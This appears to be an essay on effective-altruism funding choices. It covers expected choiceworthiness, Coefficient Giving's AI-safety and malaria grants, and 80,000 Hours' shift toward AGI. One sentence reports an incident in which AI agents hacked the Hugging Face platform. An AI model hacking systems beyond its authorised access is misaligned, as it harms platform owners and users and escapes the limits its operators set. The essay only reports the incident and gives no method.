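On Karnofsky's curve, diminishing returns barely matter to the engineer with $10,000. If AI safety charities already receive $50 million a year, the engineer's gift raises that by 0.02% and lowers the value of the next dollar by about 0.014%. Splitting the gift therefore makes sense only if the second-best cause was already within about 0.014% of the best. A gift of $10 million would lower the value of the next dollar by about 12%, and a gift of $450 million would lower it by about 80%.

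An old argument for giving to a single charity reaches the same conclusion without using a curve. If a stranger gives $100 to the charity you consider best, you will probably still give your own $100 there, because its needs are almost as great as before. Your first $100 reduces its needs no more than the stranger's did, so your second $100 should go there too.

In *How much Diversity of AGI-Risk Organizations is Optimal?*, Peter (2015), who blogs as Bayesian Investor, called the rule of giving to only one charity a good presumption. He thought most objections to it come from motives other than pure altruism. He had such motives himself and was not very worried about following the rule only roughly. For example, a donor may enjoy supporting a local hospice as well as AI safety, and need not pretend that this does the most good.

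Unusually small projects are an exception. If a researcher needs $6,000 to finish a study, the engineer can fund the whole study and should look for another use for the remaining $4,000, which may well be a second project in the same cause. Charities also benefit from having many donors, since a charity with 100 donors who give $1,000 each is less beholden to any of them than a charity with one $100,000 donor is to that donor. But nobody has to split a gift for this to happen, because each of the 100 can give everything to one charity.

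A movement can have good reason to support several causes even when almost none of its members has reason to support more than one. If a thousand engineers with $10 million between them all follow the same advice, their combined donations can run into diminishing returns even though no individual's donation does. If they give one after another and can see what others have given, each can still choose the best remaining option. But if they all give on the same day, they need to coordinate or follow someone who does.

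Participants in a 2019 EA Forum discussion, *Has your "EA worldview" changed over time?*, considered the remark that Open Philanthropy could hedge against being wrong, while everyone else had to work out which worldview was right. One of them, Gregory Lewis, did not think hedging was the best way to look at it. Uncertainty alone does not give a small donor a reason to split donations between causes. If two causes look equally good, splitting the money has the same expected value as giving it all to either one, and if one looks better, splitting has a lower expected value.

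Coefficient Giving agrees that smaller donors, and people with more conviction, may sensibly focus on one area. This fits its argument from diminishing returns but is hard to reconcile with the argument it now considers strongest, that human and animal welfare have no common measure. If so, they have none for small donors either.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Philosophers have a standard proposal for acting when unsure which moral theory is right. It treats theories much as expected value treats outcomes. For each option, the funder takes how good it is according to each theory, which philosophers call its choiceworthiness, and multiplies that by the probability that the theory is correct. The funder then adds up the results for each option and picks the one with the highest total.

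Suppose a funder has $1 million and is 90% confident that only humans matter. On that view, spending the money on nets is worth 200 units and spending it on the hen campaign is worth nothing. The funder has 10% credence in another view, on which nets are also worth 200 units but the hen campaign is worth 20,000. The expected choiceworthiness of nets is 200 and that of the hen campaign is 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,000. If returns are constant, maximizing expected choiceworthiness puts all the money into the hen campaign, even though the funder thinks hens probably don't matter. Splitting the money in proportion to credence gives $900,000 to nets and $100,000 to the hen campaign.

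The calculation assumes that a human life is worth the same number of units on both views. But someone who thks that only humans matter might hold that each life matters 1,000 times as much as it does on the other view. Nets would then be worth 200,000 units on the human-only view, their expected choiceworthiness would be about 180,000, and all the money would go to nets. Neither view contains a fact that settles which scale is correct. Karnofsky met the same problem when comparing humans and chickens, and it is the best reason to doubt that expected choiceworthiness can settle how to divide the money. The proportional split stays at 90 to 10 on either scale because it never compares the units.

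Supporters of maximising expected choiceworthiness reply that even a funder following their approach should spread a large budget, because the best cause becomes less cost-effective as it receives more money. They suggest that a careful model of diminishing returns might produce a more principled mix than a list of worldviews does. This seems right for a funder willing to choose a scale, and the ideal shares worked out above are an example. But the model doesn't determine which scale to use, and a different choice could turn a 99% share into a 1% share.

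Some people defend dividing the money as a form of caution, since it avoids the worst case, in which the funder has backed only a mistaken worldview. Such caution is harder to justify for altruists than for investors. For example, a giver might have to choose between a 60% chance of helping both of two people and a certainty of helping one of them, picked by a coin toss. A cautious giver may prefer the certainty, but both people would want the gamble, because it gives each of them a 60% chance of getting help instead of 50%.

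A better defence is that people make mistakes in moral reasoning, and dividing the money limits the damage. A funder that divides its money in proportion to its credences, and wrongly gives a bad worldview 10%, misspends a tenth of its budget. Maximising expected choiceworthiness could lead it to misspend the whole budget if the stakes are large enough under that worldview. People who distrust long chains of plausible argument have good reason to want this limit, and they can still give unfamiliar causes a substantial share.

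The limit also restricts funding for worldviews that are right. A worldview with 10% credence gets 10% of the money whether the work it recommends is expected to prevent extinction or to improve life slightly. Adjusting the shares for the stakes brings back the risk that one worldview gets nearly all the money. Sempere also mentions a proposal to choose a theory at random for each decision, with probability equal to its credence, but objects that this produces the same inconsistent exchange rates as fixed budgets.

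Funding for AI risk can depend more on the allocation method than on the funder's confidence in the cause. A rationalist billionaire who is 95% confident that AI should come first would still give 5% to other causes under a proportional split. A funder who is only 10% confident could give almost everything to AI safety by maximising expected choiceworthiness, if the stakes are high enough and the funder accepts a scale on which future people count as much as present ones.

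## Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history and over 50% more than the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In 2026 it has sharply increased its giving to both AI safety and malaria nets. These two years show how the funder practices worldview diversification when AI is advancing fast and it has much more money to give.

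### How much goes to AI

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million for 2026 by September.

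AI safety thus received about a third of the 2025 total. The funder also approved over $400 million in grants to help people and farm animals that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). AI and biosecurity together received about 40%, less than the majority that Karnofsky had expected to go to long-termist work. These shares are approximate because the funder no longer publishes a full list of its grants. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an outside tally of the published grants, counted 226 AI safety grants for 2025, worth about $400 million.

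AI's share for 2026 is harder to work out. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that the funder was on track to give away $2 billion this year. More than $1 billion for AI would be at least half of that. But Coefficient Giving has also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, which would leave nothing for biosecurity, farm animals or science. The totals probably mix money committed with money paid. Measured by commitments, AI's share is probably somewhat below half.

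Berger spent most of his career at the funder on global health, and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In the March 2026 letter he wrote that people who expect transformative AI within a few years had predicted recent progress much more accurately than he had. He now treats continued fast progress as the default, though he noted that extrapolating like this can drive bubbles. He told Smith that the early AI bets "look quite prescient". He also described the original reasoning as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". This may be close to the argument that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both rejected in 2014, depending on how low a probability he meant.

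Berger warned in the letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because creating new organisations takes a lot of grantmakers' time. Six months later, Coefficient Giving expected it to nearly triple. The funder also diversifies within AI. Berger says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and most of its AI teams hedge across timelines, while one plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years.

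The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous alignment research and wants AI systems to do part of the theoretical work. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to early July.

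Other large grants run over several years. Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, is due to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three. If the funder counts such grants in full when it approves them, its total for 2026 is higher than the amount AI safety groups will receive this year.

In September, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. The funder is especially interested in staff at leading AI companies who could do more good by starting something of their own. It says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff time is the main constraint on its AI work.

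### What GiveWell has been promised and what it has received

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. In July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). On 30 November it added $3.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. Otis Reid, who runs the funder's global health and wellbeing work, puts the total for 2026 to 2028 at $4.5 billion (*$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026).

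Most of this money has not yet reached a charity. By the end of November, the funder had made 30 grants in 2026 on GiveWell's recommendation, worth about $373.4 million, or 37% of this year's commitment and 8% of the three-year total. GiveWell will distribute the malaria money itself, partly through a new partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes. According to The Global Fund's *Global Fund and GiveWell Join Forces to Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (2026), the partnership starts with $55 million. That is less than 3% of the $2 billion for malaria.

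A grant's benefits can take years to arrive. Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever, announced in August, went to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient Giving contributed $212 million and GiveWell $64 million to buy some 90 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving 2026). GiveWell estimates that the nets will prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Part of the money came out of the $1 billion for 2026, but the Against Malaria Foundation will hand out the nets between 2027 and 2029.

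### Why the health budget grew

In July, Coefficient Giving said the most important reason for spending faster was that it expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and from new donors. Progress in AI came second, because transformative AI, if all goes well, could make the world so rich that it needs less global health funding later. Moskovitz and Tuna's long-standing wish to give faster came third. In November, Reid wrote that their wish was the main driver, and gave the expected new money and the time charities need to grow as reasons it made sense. The funder also called the increase a one-off surge in July, but in November it committed even more for 2027. Its reasons probably weren't ranked as neatly as either announcement suggests.

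The argument from future donors depends on diminishing returns over time. In an invented example, the first $100 million spent on health in any year saves a life for every $4,000, the second $100 million for every $5,000, and the third for every $8,000. A funder has $200 million for the next two years. Other donors give nothing this year but may give $200 million next year, which would use up that year's $4,000 and $5,000 opportunities.

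| Lives saved by the funder | Others give $200 million next year | Others give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It spends $100 million each year | 37,500 | 50,000 |
| It spends everything this year | 45,000 | 45,000 |

Spending everything now is the better policy if the chance that the other donors will start giving is above 40%. The funder calls this smoothing, meaning that it spends its own money early so that total spending by all donors is more even over time.

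Charities also need time to hire staff and move into new regions before they can use much larger sums. Coefficient Giving says the same about AI safety groups, so this is a reason to spend early in both causes. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it invited proposals for new health funds that could eventually absorb $100 million or more from other donors.

Diminishing returns also explain why so much of the health money goes to GiveWell. As Coefficient Giving planned to spend more, it halved the standard for its health grants, from saving a year of healthy life for about $50 to saving one for $100. GiveWell lowered its own threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, which it expects to add about $90 million in grants this year (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Coefficient Giving estimates that its new standard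 equals about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. By that estimate, GiveWell's weakest grants still do about a third more good per dollar than Coefficient Giving's weakest, so Coefficient Giving can do more good by moving money to GiveWell until the two are equal.

GiveWell's returns seem to fall more slowly than Karnofsky's rough curve implies. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. On Karnofsky's curve, an increase of that size would cut the value of the next dollar by about 46%, but GiveWell has lowered its threshold by only 25%. It may lower it again as the new money arrives. Cuts to foreign aid have also left gaps that GiveWell can fill cheaply, and about $50 million of its grants in the first half of 2026 went directly to filling them.

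Worldview diversification plays only a small part in the stated reasons. Berger thinks GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants add modestly valuable diversification alongside the funder's riskier health grants. Reid disagrees, and thinks the comparison of standards already accounts for this. That comparison covers only global health, and the announcements don't compare the last dollar spent on nets with the last dollar spent on AI safety. Diminishing returns explain when the health money should be spent and who should spend it, but the decision to have a large health budget at all still depends on worldview diversification and the wishes of Moskovitz and Tuna.

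### Expected giving from AI wealth

Much of the expected money depends on what the funder calls "extremely volatile assets". It does not name them, but *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), an essay on the EA Forum, takes them to be mainly AI wealth. IHP's *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to list their shares, and that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give roughly $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

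How much of this will go to global health is very uncertain. The funder forecasts the amount by multiplying three uncertain quantities: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that which goes to health and wellbeing. If each were half what it expects, the total would be an eighth of the forecast. The funder thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than its forecast as it is to be low or zero.

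The EA Forum essay objects that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell now depend on the same volatile source of money, so a fall in AI valuations would hurt both at once. Stan (2026) raises a similar concern about AI safety funding in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Redwood, which Coefficient Giving funds, helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face. If AI wealth pays for more of this work, independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on how much those companies are worth. Spreading grants across causes doesn't help with either problem, because the money still comes from the same source.

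### Equity from AI companies goes to malaria nets

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026 it announced that it would immediately donate any equity from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. For example, if Coefficient Giving bought 5% of an AI security start-up for $10 million and the company later sold for $1 billion, the Against Malaria Foundation would receive $50 million.

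Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the commitment is meant to keep the funder's AI policy work credibly independent. If Coefficient Giving kept the shares, critics could say that it supported a regulation to raise their value. An AI safety group that works on policy would face the same criticism if it received them, whereas a charity that distributes mosquito nets has no say in how governments regulate AI. The foundation expects no cash for some time and doesn't know what the shares will be worth. Coefficient Giving may also choose other recipients in future.

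The rule removes a direct financial interest in the companies the funder invests in. It does not address the larger potential conflict that the funder expects donations from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic and OpenAI. Berger told Smith that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

### Does the health money come at AI's expense?

Rationalists seem to have said little about the 2026 allocation. The closest thing to their objection came from the EA Forum, where *Eric Dalva's quick takes* called the $1 billion for GiveWell a bad decision. Dalva thought that donations to AI, biosecurity, American democracy and some new technologies would do much more good over ten years. Others replied that the funder had far more than $1 billion to give, and that Moskovitz had said he was increasing budgets in every category. Dalva said he was much less opposed if the health money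 wasn't displacing other causes. Moskovitz was also planning to give about $5 million of his own to Lightcone Commons, a new AI safety fund announced by Oliver Habryka, although Good Ventures had earlier stopped funding the rationality community.

Coefficient Giving's money for GiveWell probably displaces few AI safety grants in the short run. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, when the AI team hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. The money for GiveWell takes hardly any of Coefficient Giving's staff time, because GiveWell does the research.

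But money left in an account can still go to AI safety later. In Stanford PACS (2026), Tuna says she and Moskovitz are approaching a spend-down rate, a pace of giving that will eventually use up their fortune. Unless that fortune keeps growing faster than they can give it away, the $4.5 billion for GiveWell is money that AI safety will never get. Berger acknowledges in his letter that the funder still faces some zero-sum decisions between worldviews.

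Someone who thinks AI outweighs every other cause could also point out that Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good AI proposals in the same year that it halved its standard for health grants. It says it wants to concentrate on its most important AI bets and has too few staff to handle more. That is a good reason to hire grantmakers and make larger grants to groups such as Resolution that can spend the money on computing power. It justifies spending the surplus on malaria nets only if Coefficient Giving doubts that the money could be spent well on AI safety in later years, or thinks that people at risk of malaria have a claim to some of it anyway.

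## 80,000 Hours turns to artificial general intelligence, 2025

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation named after the number of hours in a typical working life, decided to put most of its effort into AI. It is short of writers and advisers rather than money. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, had enough new money in 2026 to give more to both AI safety and malaria nets.

### How it ranked problems

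Until then, 80,000 Hours had helped people choose among many causes. It published a career guide and long articles on problems and jobs, ran an interview podcast, listed about 5,000 vacancies a year on its job board, and offered free one-to-one calls. According to 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025, 59% of respondents to the 2024 survey of effective altruists said it was important for getting involved, a higher share than for anything else.

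80,000 Hours ranked problems by how large, neglected and solvable they were. At one point it defined solvability as the share of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources devoted to it. For example, two problems might be equally large, and doubling the effort might solve 5% of either, but a thousand people work on the first and a million on the second. One more person adds a thousandth of a doubling to the first problem, which solves about 0.005% of it, but only a millionth of a doubling to the second, which solves about 0.000005%. With these invented numbers, the neglected problem is the better choice by a factor of 1,000.

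The founders recount in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that they started with global health in 2009, then moved on to factory farming, and later to future generations and existential risks. Since 2016 they have put AI first. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that AI risk was rated over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated area. Readers who disagreed could take a quiz and change the assumptions.

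The podcast didn't reflect that gap. Only about 12 of its 38 main episodes in 2024 focused on AI.

### What changed in March 2025

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). Niel Bowerman, its chief executive, said in the comments that staff mainly used a Google DeepMind definition of AGI as a system that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The organisation's priorities for 2025 were to understand the risks better, explain how people could reduce them, connect people with jobs, and build a faster-moving internal culture.

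Two weeks later Bowerman gave tentative plans for each programme.

| Programme | Before | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Many causes | Nothing new that is unrelated to AGI |
| Podcast | About 40% on AI over two years | About 80% on AI |
| One-to-one advice | People interested in its top problems, especially AI | The same people, with a higher bar for those not mainly interested in AI |
| Job board | Many causes, though not equally | Fewer jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate, chosen with more help from outside evaluators such as GiveWell |
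| Headhunting | AI | AI |

Old articles and episodes on other causes would stay online, but the site might feature them less. The career guide, which covers several causes, would remain the first thing most new readers saw. Staff would judge new work by how much it helped AI go better, so some work on pandemics and nuclear weapons would still qualify. The programmes changed by different amounts because covering other causes takes more time away from AI work in some programmes than in others. Adding a malaria job to the job board takes little time away from finding AI jobs, while writing an article about malaria means writing one fewer about AI.

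The forum post calls AGI by 2030 plausible. The version on 80,000 Hours' own site, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, also gave 2030 until January 2026, when 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade". According to a footnote, staff still consider 2030 plausible but think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and they give neither period a probability above 50%.

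### The case for the change

80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for nine years while covering other causes, so the ranking alone could not justify the change. Bowerman's new argument, about timing, was that AGI might be only a few years away, that governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms around it, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people to influence them.

The post cited the forecasting site Metaculus, among other sources, as evidence. A commenter objected that an AI system could meet Metaculus's definition by passing some tests and assembling a model car, without being able to replace an office worker. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved. The forecast date had moved from around 2057 in March 2022 to 2030 three years later.

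Staff also appealed to honesty. Cody Fenwick, who answered many of the critics, said the website didn't reflect how urgent the staff thought AI was. Arden Koehler, who runs the web programme, thought that if they claimed to tell people what they needed to know for a high-impact career, they had to tell them about short AI timelines. This is a good reason to put AI on the front page but a weaker reason to stop writing about factory farming, because staff could publish on several causes and still say plainly which one they thought mattered most. They decided against this because they were short of writers and thought they could not yet cover even AI safety well.

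### Newcomers and trust

Many people find effective altruism while looking for a useful job. One of them, who now raises money for effective charities in France, wrote that they would have skipped a website about AI careers. The general site led them to see existential risk as a top priority, and they gave more to AI the previous year than to any other cause. Another critic, who works on AI full-time, cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have joined if the movement had not focused on their top cause.

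The staff mostly conceded the point. Chana Messinger, who leads the video programme, called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit" but thought it was worth it, and noted that AI no longer seems abstract to many people. Koehler hoped to reach older readers who respond to urgency. Bowerman replied that the organisation's purpose was to help solve the most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism.

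An invented example shows what the bet requires. Suppose that of 1,000 readers of a general site, 20 go into AI safety and 20 into other causes, and the organisation values an AI safety career ten times as highly as one in another cause. Together, those careers are worth 22 AI safety careers. To match that total, an AI-focused site that keeps only 700 of those readers and sends none into other causes has to move 3.1% of them into AI safety instead of 2%. That seems achievable, but readers like the French fundraiser took time to be persuaded, so counting career changes after a year or two would miss much of the loss.

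A student group organiser at the University of Chicago had been asking participants in an introductory course to apply for a call with 80,000 Hours. The group's organisers were already uneasy about presenting the calls as general advice when they knew the advisers leaned towards AI. After the announcement, they expected to send people elsewhere. Another critic said that a referral would now feel like "a bit of a bait and switch", since all the advice led to AI.

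One reply was that an adviser with strong views should declare them, as some critics of the Center for Applied Rationality had accepted in 2016. That ends the deception but doesn't restore career advice for people focused on other causes. An adviser can believe that AI matters most and still help a nurse find the best job in global health. A commenter called this client-centred counselling, as opposed to recruiting, and said that 80,000 Hours had never fully practised it and had now moved further from it.

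### Consultation, reputation and a second brand

An AI safety researcher who found the focus on AGI defensible still thought it odd that the beliefs of one organisation's staff should decide something likely to change the whole movement, though the researcher wasn't asking for a vote. A few days earlier, another commenter had argued that 80,000 Hours had less duty to share control than the people who run the EA Forum, because anyone can set up a careers service, while the Forum is close to a natural monopoly. This commenter would still have liked more notice. Messinger said 80,000 Hours had been discussing the issue for more than a year, which suggests it could have given a few months' warning.

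Several people worried that the organisation would lose credibility if AI became impressive but stalled before it was transformative. Koehler accepted that its reputation might suffer, and said that a stall would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world. A supporter asked why nobody counted the credit it would earn for being right. AI has not stalled so far, but the risk to credibility doesn't depend only on whether the forecast is right. One listener wanted the podcast to interview more well-informed sceptics, such as the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet, because a change of strategy looks more like a response to evidence when the audience can hear opposing arguments answered.

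The most popular alternative was a separate organisation or brand for AI. Its main advocate pointed out that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years earning trust and a high search ranking, which smaller groups could not quickly match. Fenwick said staff had considered a second website and might still create one. Koehler, who suggested the name "10,000 Hours", leaned against it because building an audience would take time and the matter was urgent. When someone suggested spinning off the non-AI work instead, Fenwick answered that no part of the organisation did only non-AI work.

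One commenter argued that effective altruism needs a careers service covering all causes, and another replied that it also needs a strong one for AI right now. Each thought 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. The choice depends on which gap somebody else could fill sooner. In March 2025, with AGI possible within five years, there was a strong case for using the existing brand for AI. That case is weaker now that the staff's own timelines are longer, because a second brand would have more time to grow.

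Some people who were more worried about AI than the staff were objected as well. One argued that nobody knows a safe way to build AGI, that 80,000 Hours had done harm by sending talented people to AI companies, and that it should campaign to stop development. Koehler was less pessimistic and doubted that the world would stop, but said that working out how a pause might succeed was within the new focus. In a later comment, Koehler denied that the organisation had declared its analysis finished. Bowerman had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, including human coups that use AI, the welfare of digital minds, and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

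### The proposal to commit to a reversal

In the announcement, 80,000 Hours promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. On 25 March an anonymous reader asked when it would do so, whether it would publish the signs, and how likely it thought the decision was to be a mistake. Five days later another reader proposed a public commitment that 80,000 Hours would return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. This would reassure people working on other causes that the emergency had an end.

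80,000 Hours does not seem to have replied to either. Fenwick had told an earlier critic that staff would assess their results, look for unexpected downsides and check whether events matched their expectations. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) calls itself cause-neutral and says that its work would change if it no longer considered AI the most pressing problem, but it gives no threshold for that change. This position satisfies Schubert's definition of cause neutrality but gives outsiders little to check.

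The January 2026 edit shows why a threshold would help. The staff's expected date moved back, but the strategy stayed the same. Keeping the strategy may well be right, since a dangerous technology that arrives in 2033 is still urgent, but without a prior commitment outsiders can't tell how long a delay would have been enough to change it. The proposed conditions also cover only the pace of AI progress. AI could advance as expected while the new strategy did little to make it safer, so a useful commitment would also set targets for 80,000 Hours' own results.

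### Results so far

In June 2025 the organisation revised its ranking to match the new focus. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) placed power grabs aided by AI near the top. It removed two entries, building effective altruism and research on priorities, on the grounds that they are ways of working on problems rather than problems themselves. Global health and factory farming stayed on the list and were still among the site's core problems in November 2026.

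By September 2025, people had spent more than twice as much time on 80,000 Hours' content that year as in all of 2024, mostly because of video. Its first long film, about a scenario called AI 2027, drew nearly two million views in a week, and Koehler (2026) put the total above ten million by May 2026. The staff had decided in mid-2024, before the change of strategy, to start a video programme, so the growth is better evidence for investing in video than for dropping other causes. Website visits fell in 2025, which the staff attributed mainly to a cut in marketing.

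The higher bar for one-to-one advice reduced the number of calls by about 20%. The advisers planned roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, a rate of 1,200 a year, compared with 1,317 in 2024.

The job figures are harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports that the organisation surveyed 91 employers and learned of around 181 new placements through its job board, a total not divided by cause. Employers also received more weak candidates than the year before. By September 2025, the headhunting team, which works only on AI and related roles, had counted 15 cases in which its search led someone to take a job that would probably otherwise have stayed empty. The team had automated much of its work, cutting staff time per search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes, but later shifted its effort back to searches run by people with AI's help. 80,000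 Hours (2026) reported in August that about half the people eventually hired for roles it had searched for were never in its database.

None of these numbers shows how many people would have gone into global health or animal welfare and now won't. Koehler guessed that the change would at least slightly reduce the organisation's contribution to the growth of effective altruism.

Other groups now do more of the advising outside AI. Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, said that, roughly, 80,000 Hours covers existential risks, Probably Good leans towards global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers covers animals. Probably Good restarted its one-to-one calls around the time of the announcement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, wanted a cause-neutral job board and advice service to exist, but said the Centre lacked the staff to build them.

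80,000 Hours still offers these people some help. In *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, the head of its advising team wrote that the team would still talk to people considering any of its top problems, including animal welfare. 80,000 Hours also offers a free AI career adviser that anyone can use. Its 2026 book adds two chapters on AI but is still a general career guide. The book's author, Benjamin Todd, doesn't ask every reader to bet on short timelines. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), he set out three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau, and argued that a new graduate and a senior official should plan for them differently.

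## The dispute over whether effective altruism should centre on AI

80,000 Hours made its decision only for itself, but effective altruists were already arguing about whether the whole movement should centre on AI. Some think that effective altruism did its job by drawing attention to AI, and that people should now simply work on AI safety. Others want the movement to keep its familiar causes and be united by shared principles. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill rejected both ideas and proposed that effective altruists make the transition to a society with AGI a major focus, but far from the only one.

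### Moving on to AI safety

People heavily involved in AI safety often told MacAskill that effective altruism was a legacy movement that could be left to fade. In the favourable version of this view, effective altruism showed them how important AI would be about ten years before everyone else noticed. They are grateful for this, but no longer need tools for finding the key problem of their time because they have found it. AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses.

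There is a practical case for recruiting people to AI safety directly, without first introducing them to effective altruism's other causes. In *Effective Altruism Will Be Great Again* (2026), Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, describes the old route into AI risk. Newcomers started with sympathy for a homeless man, then moved through Singer's drowning child, randomised trials, farm animals and near-misses with nuclear weapons before reaching AI. If four in five people stay interested at each of those five steps, only a third reach AI, so a direct argument that persuades half of its audience does better. An AI safety group hiring an accountant has even less reason to ask about the applicant's views on animals.

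Reardon calls the professional approach a worthwhile experiment but worries about its effects. He explained why in *The soul of EA is in trouble*, written after 80,000 Hours changed its strategy. He accepts that people working on AI need not call themselves effective altruists, since the label has baggage and the movement has always put results above purity. But he argues that AI safety is only a means of doing good, and that people who stop comparing it with other means can lose sight of that purpose.

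Effective altruists may be wrong about AI, or someone's talent and drive may make working on farm animal welfare the better choice. A movement that measures its success by how many people go into AI safety will not notice in either case. "AI safety" also covers work of very different value. Reardon met people who had finished an introductory course by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, yet seemed not to know that anyone considered AI an existential risk. The course's most digestible reading on risks began with discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars.

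He thinks organisations drift in a similar way. They work on safer, more conventional questions to gain credibility, planning to use their influence later on the risks they care about most. Reardon compares them to an idealistic young politician who makes one compromise after another and ends up voting with the party out of habit. One reader added that hiring can cause this change. New staff with outside expertise shift the culture slightly, the people most worried about extinction leave, and eventually the organisation no longer wants to use its influence on the risks it set out to address.

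Reardon's remedy is to keep looking at the alternatives. Someone who has to explain why their AI project matters more than fighting factory farming or saving children from malaria also has to explain how the project makes catastrophe less likely. He didn't think the movement had reached a crisis, and he admitted to the opposite fault of caring more about the idea of effective altruism than about impact.

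Koehler shared several of these worries but thought Reardon had misdescribed 80,000 Hours. Koehler argued that nobody can aim directly at "the good", so every organisation picks a proxy for it. 80,000 Hours used to count career changes in any cause, and now it counts people who help AI go well. Koehler considers both measures proxies and says staff still choose between them by asking what does the most good. Koehler's web team also wants readers to learn to think impartially and notice differences in scale. Koehler accepts that this makes the site more complicated and will put some people off.

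Koehler is right that the old goal was a proxy too, but the new one would be more misleading if AI turned out to be the wrong priority. Counting useful career changes in any cause would still measure roughly the right thing, whereas an organisation that counts only AI careers would report success while doing much less good. Its staff can guard against this only by comparing AI with other causes from time to time. Their recent comparison of coups with digital minds doesn't test whether AI should come first.

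Koehler also disagrees that AI safety has outgrown effective altruism. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025), Koehler argues that 80,000 Hours should keep teaching the movement's ideas and encouraging people to join it, because both help with AI.

### Keeping several causes under shared principles

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's main conferences, supports local groups and hosts the EA Forum. Its board was open to a change of direction when it looked for a new chief executive. Zachary Robinson, who got the job, announced in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (2024) that effective altruism "is not AI safety", nor any other single cause. He said the Centre would promote principles such as impartiality and a willingness to change one's mind, and let people use them to choose causes.

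Robinson argues that people in different causes learn from each other. AI safety advocates have asked animal campaigners how to get companies to adopt voluntary standards, and he doubts they would have met without a shared movement. He also cites his own history. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety without mentioning effective altruism, and failed. Robinson then joined Open Philanthropy because he wanted a career helping others as much as he could, and at first dismissed AI risk as a delusion of privileged technologists. He changed his mind after long conversations with people who shared his values, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the poor. A movement that dealt only with AI would probably never have recruited him, though one case can't show how many people a direct appeal would have won.

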